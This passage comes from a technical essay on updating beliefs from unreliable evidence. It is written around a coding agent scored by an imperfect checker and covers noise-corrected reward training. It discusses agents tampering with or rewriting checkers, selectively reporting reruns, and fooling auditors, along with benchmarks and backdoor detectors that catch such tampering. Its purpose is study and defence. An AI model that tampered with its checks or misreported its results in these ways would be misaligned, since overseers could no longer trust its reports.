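Under Pearl's rule, what the reader saw was four times as probable if the result was positive as if it was negative. The likelihood of that sight is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for someone with the disease, and 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23 for someone without it. Bayes' theorem gives

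$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.74}{0.01 \times 0.74 + 0.99 \times 0.23} \approx 0.03$$

The rules' answers differ by a factor of four because the rules assign different probabilities to a positive test result. Before anyone looked, that probability was about 6%. Pearl's method multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 20%, whereas Jeffrey's rule sets it at 80%. The designer would need a factor of about 64 to reach 80% by Pearl's method, and with that factor both rules would give 12%. Either rule can therefore produce the other's answer if the designer changes the input.

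The choice depends on what "80% sure" means. The answer is 12% if the reader is still 80% sure after taking into account that positive results are rare, and 3% if the figure describes only how the slip looked. Jacobs reads Jeffrey's rule as correction, in which the agent adjusts to a new state of affairs, and Pearl's as improvement, in which the agent factors new evidence into what it already believes. He also notes that Jeffrey's rule changes nothing if the new probabilities are the ones the agent already expected, while Pearl's changes nothing if the evidence is equally likely either way.

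Jacobs admits that his labels remain vague as guidance, and a designer can't tell from them which kind of number a given device produces. But they fit some cases well. He cites a system of several software agents whose designers wanted each agent to replace its own belief about a shared variable with the belief of the agent that reported on it, which is what Jeffrey's rule does. For a checker with known error rates, Pearl's rule is the natural choice because the rates are already likelihoods.

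### Garber's objection about repetition

Daniel Garber argued in 1980 that Field's number couldn't belong to a sensory experience, because repeating the experience would then apply the factor again. If a glimpse of a blurry screenshot had a factor of 1.5, it would raise an agent's confidence from 50% to 60%. Ten glimpses of the same screenshot would raise it to 98%, and twenty to 99.97%, even though the image would be no clearer.

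Wagner replies that we learn nothing from the repeated glimpses, so every factor after the first should be 1. This leaves the mathematics intact, since it covers only what happens once the factors are given, and Wagner complains that Garber's example led philosophers to neglect a valuable result. But the reply gives up part of what Field wanted, because he had hoped to read the factor off the physical stimulus. In Garber's case the stimulus is the same each time while the factor falls from 1.5 to 1, so the change must come from something else, presumably the agent's memory and its understanding of where the glimpses come from.

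Many cases fall between a fresh source and a pure repeat. Suppose a second checker has the same error rates as the honest checker, but half the time it copies the first checker's verdict. If the first verdict was a pass, the second checker passes good work 95% of the time and bad work 60% of the time. Its pass then has a Bayes factor of about 1.6, compared with 4.5 for an independent checker and 1 for a perfect copy. Together, the two passes raise the agent's probability that the work is good from 50% to about 88%. The agent can't tell from the second verdict alone which factor to use, because a "pass" looks the same in all three cases.

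Training on ordinary labels has a similar weakness. If a dataset labels an example "good" with no allowance for doubt, each additional copy pushes the model's predicted probability of "good" closer to 1, even if one careless reviewer produced all the copies.

The philosopher Frank Döring raised a different difficulty for the claim that identical learning means identical Bayes factors. Suppose you are almost sure that a shirt is blue and I am almost sure that it isn't. We both glimpse it under a neon light, and it looks bluish-green to each of us. It seems that you should become less confident that the shirt is blue, and I should become more confident that it is. Your Bayes factor for blue would then be below 1 and mine above 1, although we had the same glimpse.

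A defender of fixed factors can answer that one of us is making a mistake. If we agree about how blue shirts and other shirts look under neon light, then the glimpse is either more or less probable for a blue shirt, and it should move us both in the same direction. If we disagree, we have different likelihoods, so our factors can differ too. This answer seems right for independent readers of a known instrument, such as a checker with measured error rates. It is less convincing for people who have no settled view about neon light and are partly using the glimpse itself to work out how far to trust it.

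Other examples support using the factors. Brian Skyrms worried that someone who catches a dim glimpse of a crow, and so gives a low probability to its being black, would have to lower their confidence that all crows are black. Anyone could then undermine a theory just by making observations in the dark. Marc Lange answered that if the bird looked roughly as any dark object would in that light, the glimpse slightly raised the odds that it was black. The low final probability reflects how little the observer could see, and a factor just above 1 correctly represents the slight support the glimpse gave.

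### Whether order dependence is a defect

Lange also defended Jeffrey's rule as it stands, arguing in 2000 that reversing a sequence of probabilities does not reverse the experiences behind them. In an example from Daniel Osherson, a look at the sky raises your credence in rain from 50% to 70%. If a weather report had first lowered it to 30%, and looking at the sky still brought it to 70%, you must have seen a more threatening sky, since the Bayes factor would be 5.4 instead of 2.3. Someone who swaps the numbers has therefore described different experiences, and a rule is not flawed because different experiences lead to different beliefs.

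Lange and Wagner agree that the same final probability need not mean the same evidence. Wagner also identifies what stays the same when the evidence is the same, which lets an agent calculate the probabilities it would have reached in the other order. Lange's defence leaves each new probability to the agent's judgement.

Lisa Cassell, in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (2020), replies that if Lange is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule can carry different information depending on the order in which they arrive. In ordinary conditioning, the input is a proposition such as "the checker returned a pass", which carries the same information whether it arrives first or last. Cassell concludes that Jeffrey's framework is defective either way, because it either fails to commute its inputs or has the wrong kind of inputs. This is a strong objection to treating the new probability as the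 evidence, but a weaker one to Jeffrey's own position, on which the new probability is a judgement that the agent makes after taking in the evidence.

James Hawthorne attributes the order dependence to how people combine successive Jeffrey shifts. Jeffrey's rule covers a single update, and the usual way of extending it to a sequence is only one option. Hawthorne compares it with two alternatives that extend the rigidity requirement and make the order irrelevant. On his account, one can accept Jeffrey's rule for a single signal and still deny that the order of several signals should matter.

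In some cases, order should matter. In an example from Roger Rosenkrantz, a child who has knocked over a jar of paint has good reason to expect a spanking if a parent laughs and then scowls, but not if the parent scowls and then laughs. Lange's answer is that a scowl turning into a laugh is different evidence from a laugh turning into a scowl. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a pundit who gives a serious opinion if you consult him first but takes offence and says wild things if you consult a rival before him. By contrast, in another of Döring's examples, an investigator who works out where a bomb exploded in an aeroplane from the rows of intact seats should reach the same answer whether starting at the front or the back.

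These cases differ in whether the order carries information. The seats do not change while the investigator walks down the aisle, but the parent's mood changes and the pundit reacts to what you have done. A coding agent encounters both kinds of case. If two checkers examine the same version of a program, it shouldn't matter which one reports first. But if the program passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday, after the agent has edited it, the failure is better evidence about the current version. An agent with fixed factors can handle this by treating "works on Monday" and "works on Tuesday" as separate propositions, so that each verdict is direct evidence only about the day it was given.

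### When someone else controls the signals

When two checkers disagree and each verdict sets the agent's credence to a given value, someone who wants the agent to believe its work is good only has to make the passing verdict arrive last. The order has no effect if each verdict instead multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

Repeating a Jeffrey shift changes nothing, and even alternating between shifts on related propositions has a limited effect. If the two web-page signals alternate forever, each time setting A or B to 60%, the agent's probabilities settle at about 41% that both pages are right, 19% that only A is, 19% that only B is, and 21% that neither is. Each page therefore stays at 60%. If each signal instead multiplies the odds by 3:2, the agent becomes practically certain that both pages are right.

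This matters most when a low prior should have kept the agent from a false conclusion. Suppose an agent gives its work a 1% chance of being good. One pass that multiplies the odds by 4.5 raises that chance to 4.3%, and seven such passes, each counted at full weight, raise it above 99%. If all seven come from one broken checker, the estimate should have stayed near 4.3% or lower, and working out the right figure requires a model of how one fault could produce every pass.

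On Wagner's account, an agent that recognises the repeats gives them a factor of 1, so the attack fails. Lange could say something similar about order, since an agent that judges each signal afresh would not forget an early fail when a pass arrives. Both defences depend on judgement that neither formula contains. Whoever controls the order of the signals can still manipulate a program that applies Jeffrey's rule mechanically, and whoever controls their number can still manipulate one that multiplies by a fixed factor.

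The learner itself may control what gets reported. Suppose the honest checker's errors vary randomly between runs, and the agent reruns it up to five times and reports only whether it got a pass. Good work will almost always pass at least once, but bad work will too with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The report "it passed" then has a Bayes factor of about 1.5, so it should raise a reader's confidence that the work is good from 50% to only 60%. A reader who used the checker's usual factor of 4.5 would move to 82%, misled by the agent's choice of when to stop even though every verdict was honest.

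A fixed factor limits the damage from a single false signal, as long as the designer chooses the factor. The agent in the previous section had a prior of 1% and went to 99% when a false input of 0.99 set its credence. If it instead treats that input as odds of 99 to 1 and multiplies its prior odds by 99, it reaches 50%. That is still a large jump, and a channel that can send 0.9999 would take the agent to 99%. A designer can prevent this by capping the factor at the strength that the channel's error rates justify, but the cap doesn't limit the combined effect of repeated signals.

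A fixed factor also becomes incorrect when the agent tampers with the checker. If everything now passes, an agent or designer who keeps multiplying by 4.5 will grow more confident with every uninformative pass. Someone who discovers the tampering can divide out the old factors if they were recorded. It is less clear whether the agent could make this correction by following its own rule, because Weisberg has argued that a rule that makes order irrelevant cannot also let background beliefs determine how strongly an experience supports a claim.

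## The view that the report is certain and its source must be modelled

An orthodox Bayesian would say that the coding agent should condition on the fact that the checker made its report, which the agent does not doubt, and put its uncertainty into a model of the checker. On this view, Jeffrey and Field both put the doubt in the wrong place. The order of the reports then makes no difference, because conditioning on one report and then another gives the same result as conditioning on both at once. Background beliefs can still affect how strongly a report counts as evidence, since the model can include any fault the agent considers possible.

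In such a model, reports are evidence about their sources as well as about the world. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, works through a case with three witnesses who are equally likely to lie. Two agree and the third contradicts them. Without a separate rule about trusting majorities, the model gives an 83% probability that each of the first two saw what they reported, and a 76% probability that the third did.

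### A checker that may be stuck

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the checker is stuck, so that it returns a pass whatever it examines, and that this chance is the same for good and bad work. If it isn't stuck, it has its usual error rates. Work can then pass because the checker is stuck or because a working checker accepts it:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good}) = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$$

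$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad}) = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

A pass now has a Bayes factor of 0.91/0.28, or 3.25, instead of 4.5. If half of the work is good, one pass raises the agent's credence that a given piece is good to 3.25/4.25, or about 0.765.

The agent then runs the checker on the same work again. Assume that a working checker errs independently on each run and that a stuck one stays stuck. The probability of *n* passes in a row is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9^n$ if the work is good and $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^n$ if it is bad. Since the two were equally probable at the start,

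$$P(\text{good} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9^n}{0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9^n + 0.9 \times 0.2^n}$$

| Passes in a row | Credence that the work is good | Credence that the checker is stuck | Credence in good work if every pass multiplies the odds by 3.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.168 | 0.765 |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.207 | 0.914 |
| 3 | 0.876 | 0.232 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.863 | 0.273 | 0.997 |
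| 10 | 0.805 | 0.389 | above 0.9999 |
| 20 | 0.677 | 0.646 | above 0.9999 |
| 50 | 0.511 | 0.977 | above 0.9999 |

The last column comes from odds of $3.25^n$, which grow without limit and would be correct only if the checker had a fresh 10% chance of being stuck on every run. A single lasting fault can explain all the passes together, so the Bayes factor falls from 3.25 for the first pass to 1.88 for the second, 1.16 for the third and 0.97 for the fourth. The fourth pass is therefore weak evidence that the work is bad. Bad work that has passed three times was almost certainly checked by a stuck checker, so it has a 95% chance of passing again. Good work that has passed three times was probably checked by a working checker, which rejects good work one time in ten, so its chance of passing again is only 91%. After many passes the powers of 0.9 and 0.2 approach zero, leaving 0.1/0.2, and the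 agent's probability that the work is good returns to 0.5.

A fail can therefore raise the agent's credence that the work is good. In this model a stuck checker never returns a fail, so a fail after three passes rules out a stuck checker, and only the working checker's factors apply, $4.5^3 \times 1/8$. The credence rises from 0.876 after the three passes to 0.919 after the fail.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police identity parades, where a badly run parade may lead every witness to pick the suspect. Using error rates from experiments with eyewitnesses, they found that even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased in this way, ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three. They suggest this supports a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant whom all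 of them condemned.

Credence returns to 0.5 only if the fault is equally likely for good and bad work. Gunn and colleagues note that if it isn't, evidence of the fault is also evidence about the answer. This matters for tampering. Suppose a designer thinks an agent that can't fix a bug is more likely to rewrite the checker, so the checker is stuck for 18% of bad work and 2% of good work. The overall rate is still 10%. One pass should raise the designer's credence in good work to 0.724, but twenty passes should lower it to 0.44, and further passes should lower it towards 0.1.

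### When a shift of belief can count as conditioning

This approach is harder to apply when no explicit report exists, as with a neural network that looks at a screenshot and moves the agent's credence from 0.5 to 0.8. Diaconis and Zabell worked out when one can treat such a change as conditioning anyway. Let *p* be the old credences and *q* the new ones. The change qualifies if some larger space of possibilities gives every original possibility its old probability and also contains a proposition *E* such that conditioning on *E* produces *q*. Their theorem is that such a space exists exactly when there is a number *B* for which

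$$q(w) \le B\,p(w) \quad \text{for every possible world } w$$

This is now called superconditioning. The condition is necessary because conditioning on *E* can't multiply any probability by more than 1/P(*E*). It is also sufficient, because one can give *E* a probability of 1/*B*, let *q* be the credences if *E* is true, and assign the remaining probability to the case where *E* is false. For the screenshot, *B* is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so *E* has probability 0.625. *E* would be a signal that accompanies all good pages and a quarter of bad ones.

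When there are finitely many worlds, this excludes only changes that raise a probability from zero. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) applies a stricter test, which considers every new set of credences the agent might adopt. One can represent the whole plan as learning which of several exclusive propositions is true if and only if the old credences are a weighted average of the possible new ones. This condition is a general form of reflection, the principle that present credence should equal the expected value of one's future credence. The honest checker satisfies it, since a 55% chance of moving to 0.818 and a 45% chance of moving to 0.111 average out at 0.5. An agent that would move from 0.5 to 0.8 after a pass and to 0.6 after a fail violates it. That agent would become more confident whatever happened, and no evidence could justify such a plan.

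Passing the test doesn't show that an agent has learned anything. Suppose the agent tosses a coin and moves its probability that the work is good from 0.5 to 0.8 on heads and to 0.2 on tails. These average 0.5, so the theorem provides a larger space in which heads is evidence of good work, even though the real coin has nothing to do with the work. Huttegger accepts that the added propositions may be mere mathematical artefacts and treats their existence as, at best, a necessary condition for rational learning. This is a serious limitation for a designer, because the theorem shows only that a suitable *E* could exist. The designer still has to find out what produced the signal and how often it does so when the work is bad.

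### Whether any report is certain

The philosopher David Lewis held that ideally rational agents always update by conditioning. According to Huttegger, Lewis did not think this conflicted with Jeffrey's view, because his own advice was for an idealised subject who never mistakes the evidence, while Jeffrey's was for fallible people. Brian Skyrms suggested that one machine could combine the two. The probabilities an engineer can read might shift without conditioning on anything, while the machine's lower-level code conditions on propositions the engineer never sees.

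Jeffrey replies that no layer of the agent supplies a certain report. The agent could have misread the checker's output, so "the checker returned a pass" is not quite certain. It might retreat to "my log contains a 1", or further to "this memory cell is on". Each retreat makes the statement safer but less informative about the bug fix. The imagined Jeffrey in Demski's dialogue poses this dilemma.

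A defender of conditioning can add each doubt to the model of the channel. If the agent misreads 1% of fails as passes, it can condition on "I registered a pass", which has probability 0.901 for good work and 0.208 for bad work. The Bayes factor drops from 4.5 to 4.33, and the rest of the method stays the same. The agent must still be certain of something. As Schwarz explains in discussing work by Isaacs and Russell, the standard picture assumes that the agent's cognitive system is perfectly sensitive to some aspect of the world, so that it is sure to update on *E* if *E* is true and sure not to otherwise.

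Assuming that the report is certain is a lot to assume for a person listening to a voice, but it is much more reasonable for a program whose update runs only when a memory cell holds a 1. Jeffrey's reply regains some force if the agent can edit its own logs, because the agent may later condition on a report that it wrote itself.

### Faults that the model omits or cannot detect

The result of the stuck-checker calculation is sensitive to the prior probability of the fault. With a 10% prior, an unbroken run of passes never raises the agent's credence in good work above 0.876. With a 1% prior, the credence peaks at 0.983 on the fifth pass and is still 0.93 on the twentieth, when the credence of the agent with the 10% prior has dropped to 0.68. A designer can measure ordinary error rates on work of known quality, but must largely guess the probability of a fault that nobody has yet seen.

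Leaving a fault out of the model gives it a prior of zero, so no number of reports will lead the agent to suspect it. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs and Stein, 2023) has an example that shows what can go wrong, although the paper uses it for a different purpose. A disease affects 5% of people. A test is positive for 90% of those who have it and negative for 95% of those who don't. Someone takes the test three times and gets two positives and a negative. Conditioning on each result gives a 64% probability of disease, while Jeffrey's rule, applied to the proportions of positive and negative results, gives 33%. If the person takes 3,000 tests and gets 2,000 positives, Jeffrey's rule still gives 33%, but conditioning makes the disease practically certain.

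3,000 working tests should produce about 300 negatives for someone with the disease and about 2,850 for someone without it, so 1,000 negatives fits neither case. A sensible doctor would suspect the test, but the model has no hypothesis in which the test is faulty, so conditioning leads to whichever of its two explanations fits less badly.

An agent whose model includes every fault may still be unable to tell some hypotheses apart. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible series of reports, conditioning on the reports leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. "The work is good and the checker is stuck" and "the work is bad and the checker is stuck" are such a pair. According to a theorem discussed in a later section, this ambiguity can make a Bayesian agent fail completely when the reports are its own rewards. Gunn and colleagues point out that if a faulty test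 still responds slightly to the truth, confidence first falls as the fault becomes apparent and then rises again as the weak evidence accumulates. If the checker is completely stuck, the agent needs other evidence, such as the checker's code or a maintainer's review.

### Detecting tampered measurements

The internals of a neural network may also provide such evidence. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets to test this. Each example has several measurements of one outcome. The measurements are always right in a trusted set of simple examples, but a larger untrusted set includes "fake positives", in which every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. A detector has to distinguish these from real positives without access to the true outcome of any untrusted example.

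In the diamond dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the code for the other two measurements. A second dataset consists of stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead of making the money. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the true outcomes.

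Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements. They hoped it could predict them well only by determining whether the diamond was there, in which case its internal activations would contain the answer. Their best technique on these two datasets uses failed tampering, such as when an AI fakes one camera's footage but not another's, so the recordings conflict. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to distinguish untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples. They then applied it to examples in which every measurement was positive, where it should flag those that resemble failed tampering.

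They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. On a third, rather contrived dataset about edited texts, the probe beat simple baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true outcomes. No technique beat the simplest baselines on the fourth dataset, which is closest to the coding agent's situation because the task is to detect whether a function that passes all its tests is actually correct.

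That failure is informative, though Roger and colleagues were unsure whether the techniques or the dataset caused it. An honest mistake in a function often makes some tests fail and others pass, so conflicting results are poor evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues also acknowledge that entirely successful tampering would leave no trace in the measurements. The probe needs enough failed tampering attempts to learn from, and a competent agent might not provide them. The experiments also did not include an agent that was trying to evade detection.

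*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports a rerun of the diamond and story tests in which the same probe scored higher, at 0.985 and 0.961. The difference may come from training details, and Daniels and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. Their method, ACE, does not need failed attempts. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted examples and pushes them to disagree confidently about the untrusted examples on which they already disagree most. Ideally, one learns to predict the measurements and the other the outcome. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond test but did less well on the story test.

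Results on related problems are mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. Their detectors learned what the activations looked like on easy, correctly answered questions and flagged hard questions where the activations differed. Some worked very well on arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. Using a larger set of names usually made detection harder, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly been detecting the names instead of the faulty reasoning.

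An adversary can also evade detectors that read activations by making harmful behaviour produce normal-looking activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses changes in a model's loss instead. The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how the loss changes on trusted examples and on the input under test. If the losses rise and fall together, the model is probably handling both in the same way; otherwise, the method flags the input. It scored at least 0.98 on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including backdoors built to hide from activation-based detectors. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger that someone has planted in the model, so these results are only indirect evidence about an agent that discovers for itself how to fool its checker.

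## The view that error rates can be estimated and corrected in training

Working out which reports are false is hard, but a learner that trains on many thousands of them may not need to. Methods from research on noisy labels need only the rates at which the checker rejects good work and accepts bad work. Designers who know these rates can adjust the training so that the errors cancel out over many examples.

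Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved an early result of this kind in 1988. They considered a learner whose labels each flip with the same probability, below one half, and who chooses from a finite list of candidate rules. With enough examples, the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels will almost certainly be nearly right. Noise increases the number of examples the learner needs, but it does not change which rule has the fewest disagreements on average.

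### The noise matrix and the corrected reward

A noise matrix lists the probability of each recorded label given each true one. For the honest checker, the rows below stand for good and bad work and the columns for a pass and a fail:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two rows are enough only if the errors are random in the sense described earlier, where the chance of an error depends only on the true label ("class-conditional noise"). Every good fix must have the same 10% chance of failing, whether it is a one-line change or a rewrite.

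Let $r$ be the true reward, 1 for good work and 0 for bad, and let $\tilde r$ be the observed reward. Write $\rho^+$ for the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false-negative rate. Good work passes with probability $1-\rho^-$ and bad work with probability $\rho^+$, so the average observed reward is

$$E[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r = \rho^+ + J\,r$$

J is one minus the sum of the two error rates. It equals the pass rate of good work minus that of bad work, and is also the determinant of the noise matrix. The honest checker has a J of 0.7, a perfect checker has a J of 1, and a checker that passes good and bad work equally often has a J of 0, however strict or lenient it is. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) identifies J as Youden's index and shows that its sign determines whether uncorrected training moves towards good work or away from it.

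Solving the equation for $r$ gives the corrected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

With the honest checker's rates, a pass pays (1 − 0.2)/0.7, or 1.143, and a fail pays (0 − 0.2)/0.7, or −0.286. The averages come out as they should:

$$\text{good work: } 0.9 \times 1.143 + 0.1 \times (-0.286) = 1$$

$$\text{bad work: } 0.2 \times 1.143 + 0.8 \times (-0.286) = 0$$

In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues worked out a general version of the correction for any loss function used with binary labels. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, by Omar El Mansouri and colleagues, applies it to the rewards used to train language models.

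The corrected rewards are poor estimates of the true reward for any particular piece of work. If half of the work is good, their squared error averages 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 a designer would get by guessing 0.5 every time. Conditioning on the verdict gives a credence that the work is good of 0.818 after a pass and 0.111 after a fail, and the average squared error of these credences is only 0.126. But a designer who used them as rewards would give good work 0.747 on average and bad work 0.253, which halves the difference between them, and would have to recalculate the rewards whenever the share of good work changed. The credence is the right number for deciding whether to merge one fix, while the corrected reward suits a designer who is adding up a million verdicts and wants the errors to cancel whatever share of the work is good.

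The errors cancel more slowly when J is small. A checker with error rates of 0.4 and 0.5 has a J of 0.1, so a pass gets a reward of 6 and a fail gets −4. The average reward is still 1 for good work and 0 for bad work, but individual rewards vary so much that the designer needs about 136 times as many verdicts as with the honest checker to estimate the average for good work equally well.

### Backward and forward correction

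Giorgio Patrini and colleagues described two ways of using a noise matrix to train deep networks in 2017. Backward correction, which includes the formula above, works back from the recorded label by applying the inverse of the matrix. In supervised learning, it replaces the loss for each recorded label with a mixture. Let $\ell_g$ be the model's loss if the true label is "good" and $\ell_b$ its loss if the true label is "bad". The corrected losses for the honest checker's verdicts are

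$$\text{pass: } \frac{0.8\,\ell_g - 0.1\,\ell_b}{0.7} \qquad\qquad \text{fail: } \frac{0.9\,\ell_b - 0.2\,\ell_g}{0.7}$$

For good work, the average of the first and the second, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, is exactly $\ell_g$. The corresponding weighted average for bad work is $\ell_b$.

Forward correction keeps the recorded labels and adjusts the model's prediction before comparing it with them. If the model gives a piece of work a probability $r$ of being good, the implied probability of a pass is $0.2 + 0.7r$, and the loss compares that probability with the recorded verdict. An earlier section described a model that couldn't distinguish good work from bad and learned to predict 0.55, the share of work that passes. With forward correction, that model minimizes its loss when $0.2 + 0.7r = 0.55$, which gives $r = 0.5$, the true share of good work.

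Both methods give the right answer with unlimited data, but they differ when a large network sees each label many times. The backward loss for a pass includes $-0.1\,\ell_b$, and $\ell_b$ grows without limit as the model's probability that the work is good approaches 1. A network that memorises its labels can therefore push the corrected loss towards minus infinity, so training encourages the overconfidence that the designer wanted to avoid. The forward loss for a pass cannot fall below −log 0.9, because it includes a 10% chance of a fail even when the model's probability that the work is good is 1.

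Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive both corrections for language models trained against automatic checkers in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their forward version changes how much each answer contributes to the update, and it needs only the false-negative rate. For example, a pass can count as 0.1, the false-negative rate, and a fail as −0.9. Good work then averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 0, and bad work averages 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or −0.7. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward does not change the average policy update, so this is equivalent to a reward of 0.7 for good work and 0 for bad. That is the clean reward multiplied by J, and the designer does not have to divide by J or know the false-positive rate to get it.

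The raw verdicts, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, also have averages 0.7 apart. So if error rates are the same for every question, and the update simply compares rewards, uncorrected training already moves in the right direction on average. A correction then changes only the size of the average step and how much the steps vary. When error rates differ between questions, a correction can also change the direction, but only if the designer knows how they differ.

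### Training without known rates

A designer who can't measure the noise matrix may be able to choose a loss that is less sensitive to it. Take the absolute loss, which is the probability the model gave to the wrong label. If the loss is ℓ when the label is right, it is 1 − ℓ when the label has flipped. With a flip probability ε, the average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,(1-\ell) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell$$

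As long as ε is below one half, whatever minimizes this also minimizes ℓ, so the designer does not need to know ε. The result does not fully hold for unequal error rates. With the honest checker, a model trained this way would classify work as good whenever it predicts that a pass is more likely than a fail, which happens when the chance that the work is good exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

The usual logarithmic loss is more vulnerable because it gives the most weight to labels that the model considers unlikely. When the recorded label has a probability of 0.01, raising that probability reduces the logarithmic loss 100 times as fast as the absolute loss. Many of these unlikely labels are mistakes, but others belong to correct examples that the model has not yet learned, and a network trained with the absolute loss may take very long to learn them. Generalised cross-entropy, proposed in 2018,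 is a compromise between the two. Its loss is $(1 - r^q)/q$, where $r$ is the probability given to the recorded label. The designer chooses $q$ between 0, where the loss approaches the logarithmic loss, and 1, where it equals the absolute loss.

Large networks can memorise even random labels, but they tend to do so late in training. Correct labels of the same kind push the network's parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up, while scattered errors push in different directions and mostly cancel. Once the network predicts the correct labels well, most of the remaining loss comes from labels that contradict the general pattern, which the network can fit only by learning them one by one. Designers use this order by stopping early, or by training briefly and then discarding or down-weighting the examples with the highest losses.

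*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. Early in training, the model's accuracy rises on both correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, but later its accuracy on the mislabelled ones falls behind. The paper's method, which builds on this pattern, replaces a suspect label with the model's own majority answer if that answer has been growing more common and has stayed the same across updates.

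All these methods have trouble telling a wrong label from a hard question. The problem is especially severe for MaxRL, a training algorithm that gives extra weight to rare successes. If one of 16 attempts passes, that attempt gets a weight of 15, which is useful if the success is real but harmful if the checker made a mistake. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford student project by Budianu and Bejar, found that filtering out suspected errors also removed real successes of this kind. *VRPO* (2026) leaves the filtering to a value model, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect. With extra training to help the value model ignore noise, VRPO beat standard algorithms on dialogue, mathematics and science questions. It needs no error rates, but a designer has to trust that the second network has learned to ignore the right things.

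### Where the rates come from

The simplest way to find the error rates is to run the checker on work of known quality. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of a dataset of school mathematics problems, about 1,494 examples, and made half of the answers wrong by changing numbers. They then counted how often two reward models, neural networks trained to score answers, misjudged each half. One model accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers (false positives) and rejected 32.4% of the right ones (false negatives). The other accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. By their bound, a sample of this size is enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence.

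That bound covers only sampling error. A model in training makes different mistakes from those created by altering numbers in a correct solution, and the reward model may accept the model's own mistakes more often. A false-positive rate of 2.0% on altered answers may therefore be much too low for the answers the model produces in training.

Feedback of known quality can also be hard to find. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared the three or so tests that come with each task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with about a hundred stricter ones. During training with the original tests, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the stricter set. An audit that properly reviewed each task and program confirmed that only 48% of these were wrong. A designer who treated the stricter tests as the truth would have estimated the false-positive rate at roughly double the audited figure.

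Some errors can be found without true labels. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrites a reference answer into equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. If a checker rejects one of these, it has made a false-negative error, and no human needs to judge the case. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four common checkers in this way. The method does not measure false positives, and its estimate of the false-negative rate depends on how often models write answers in each form.

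Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi put the share rechecked at about 10%. If 60 of 100 answers pass and the recheck suggests that 10 of the 40 rejected answers were correct, the checker has rejected 10 of 70 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 14%. This assumes that nearly all accepted answers are correct, which is reasonable for rule-based checkers in mathematics, where Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% are.

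The second checker's own errors affect the estimate. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. A second checker with those error rates would approve about 18 of the 40 rejected answers instead of 10, and the designer would estimate a false-negative rate of 24%.

Without outside information, the error rates can be impossible to determine. The honest checker passes 55% of work when half of it is good. A perfect checker would also pass 55% if 55% of the work were good, and no number of single verdicts could distinguish the two cases.

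Repeated verdicts help if the errors vary independently from run to run. With the honest checker, 55% of work would pass once, 42.5% would pass twice in a row, and 36.9% would pass three times in a row. These three figures are enough to solve for the three unknowns, the share of good work and the two error rates. Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout gives the same figures, so the designer has to assume that the checker passes good work more often than bad.

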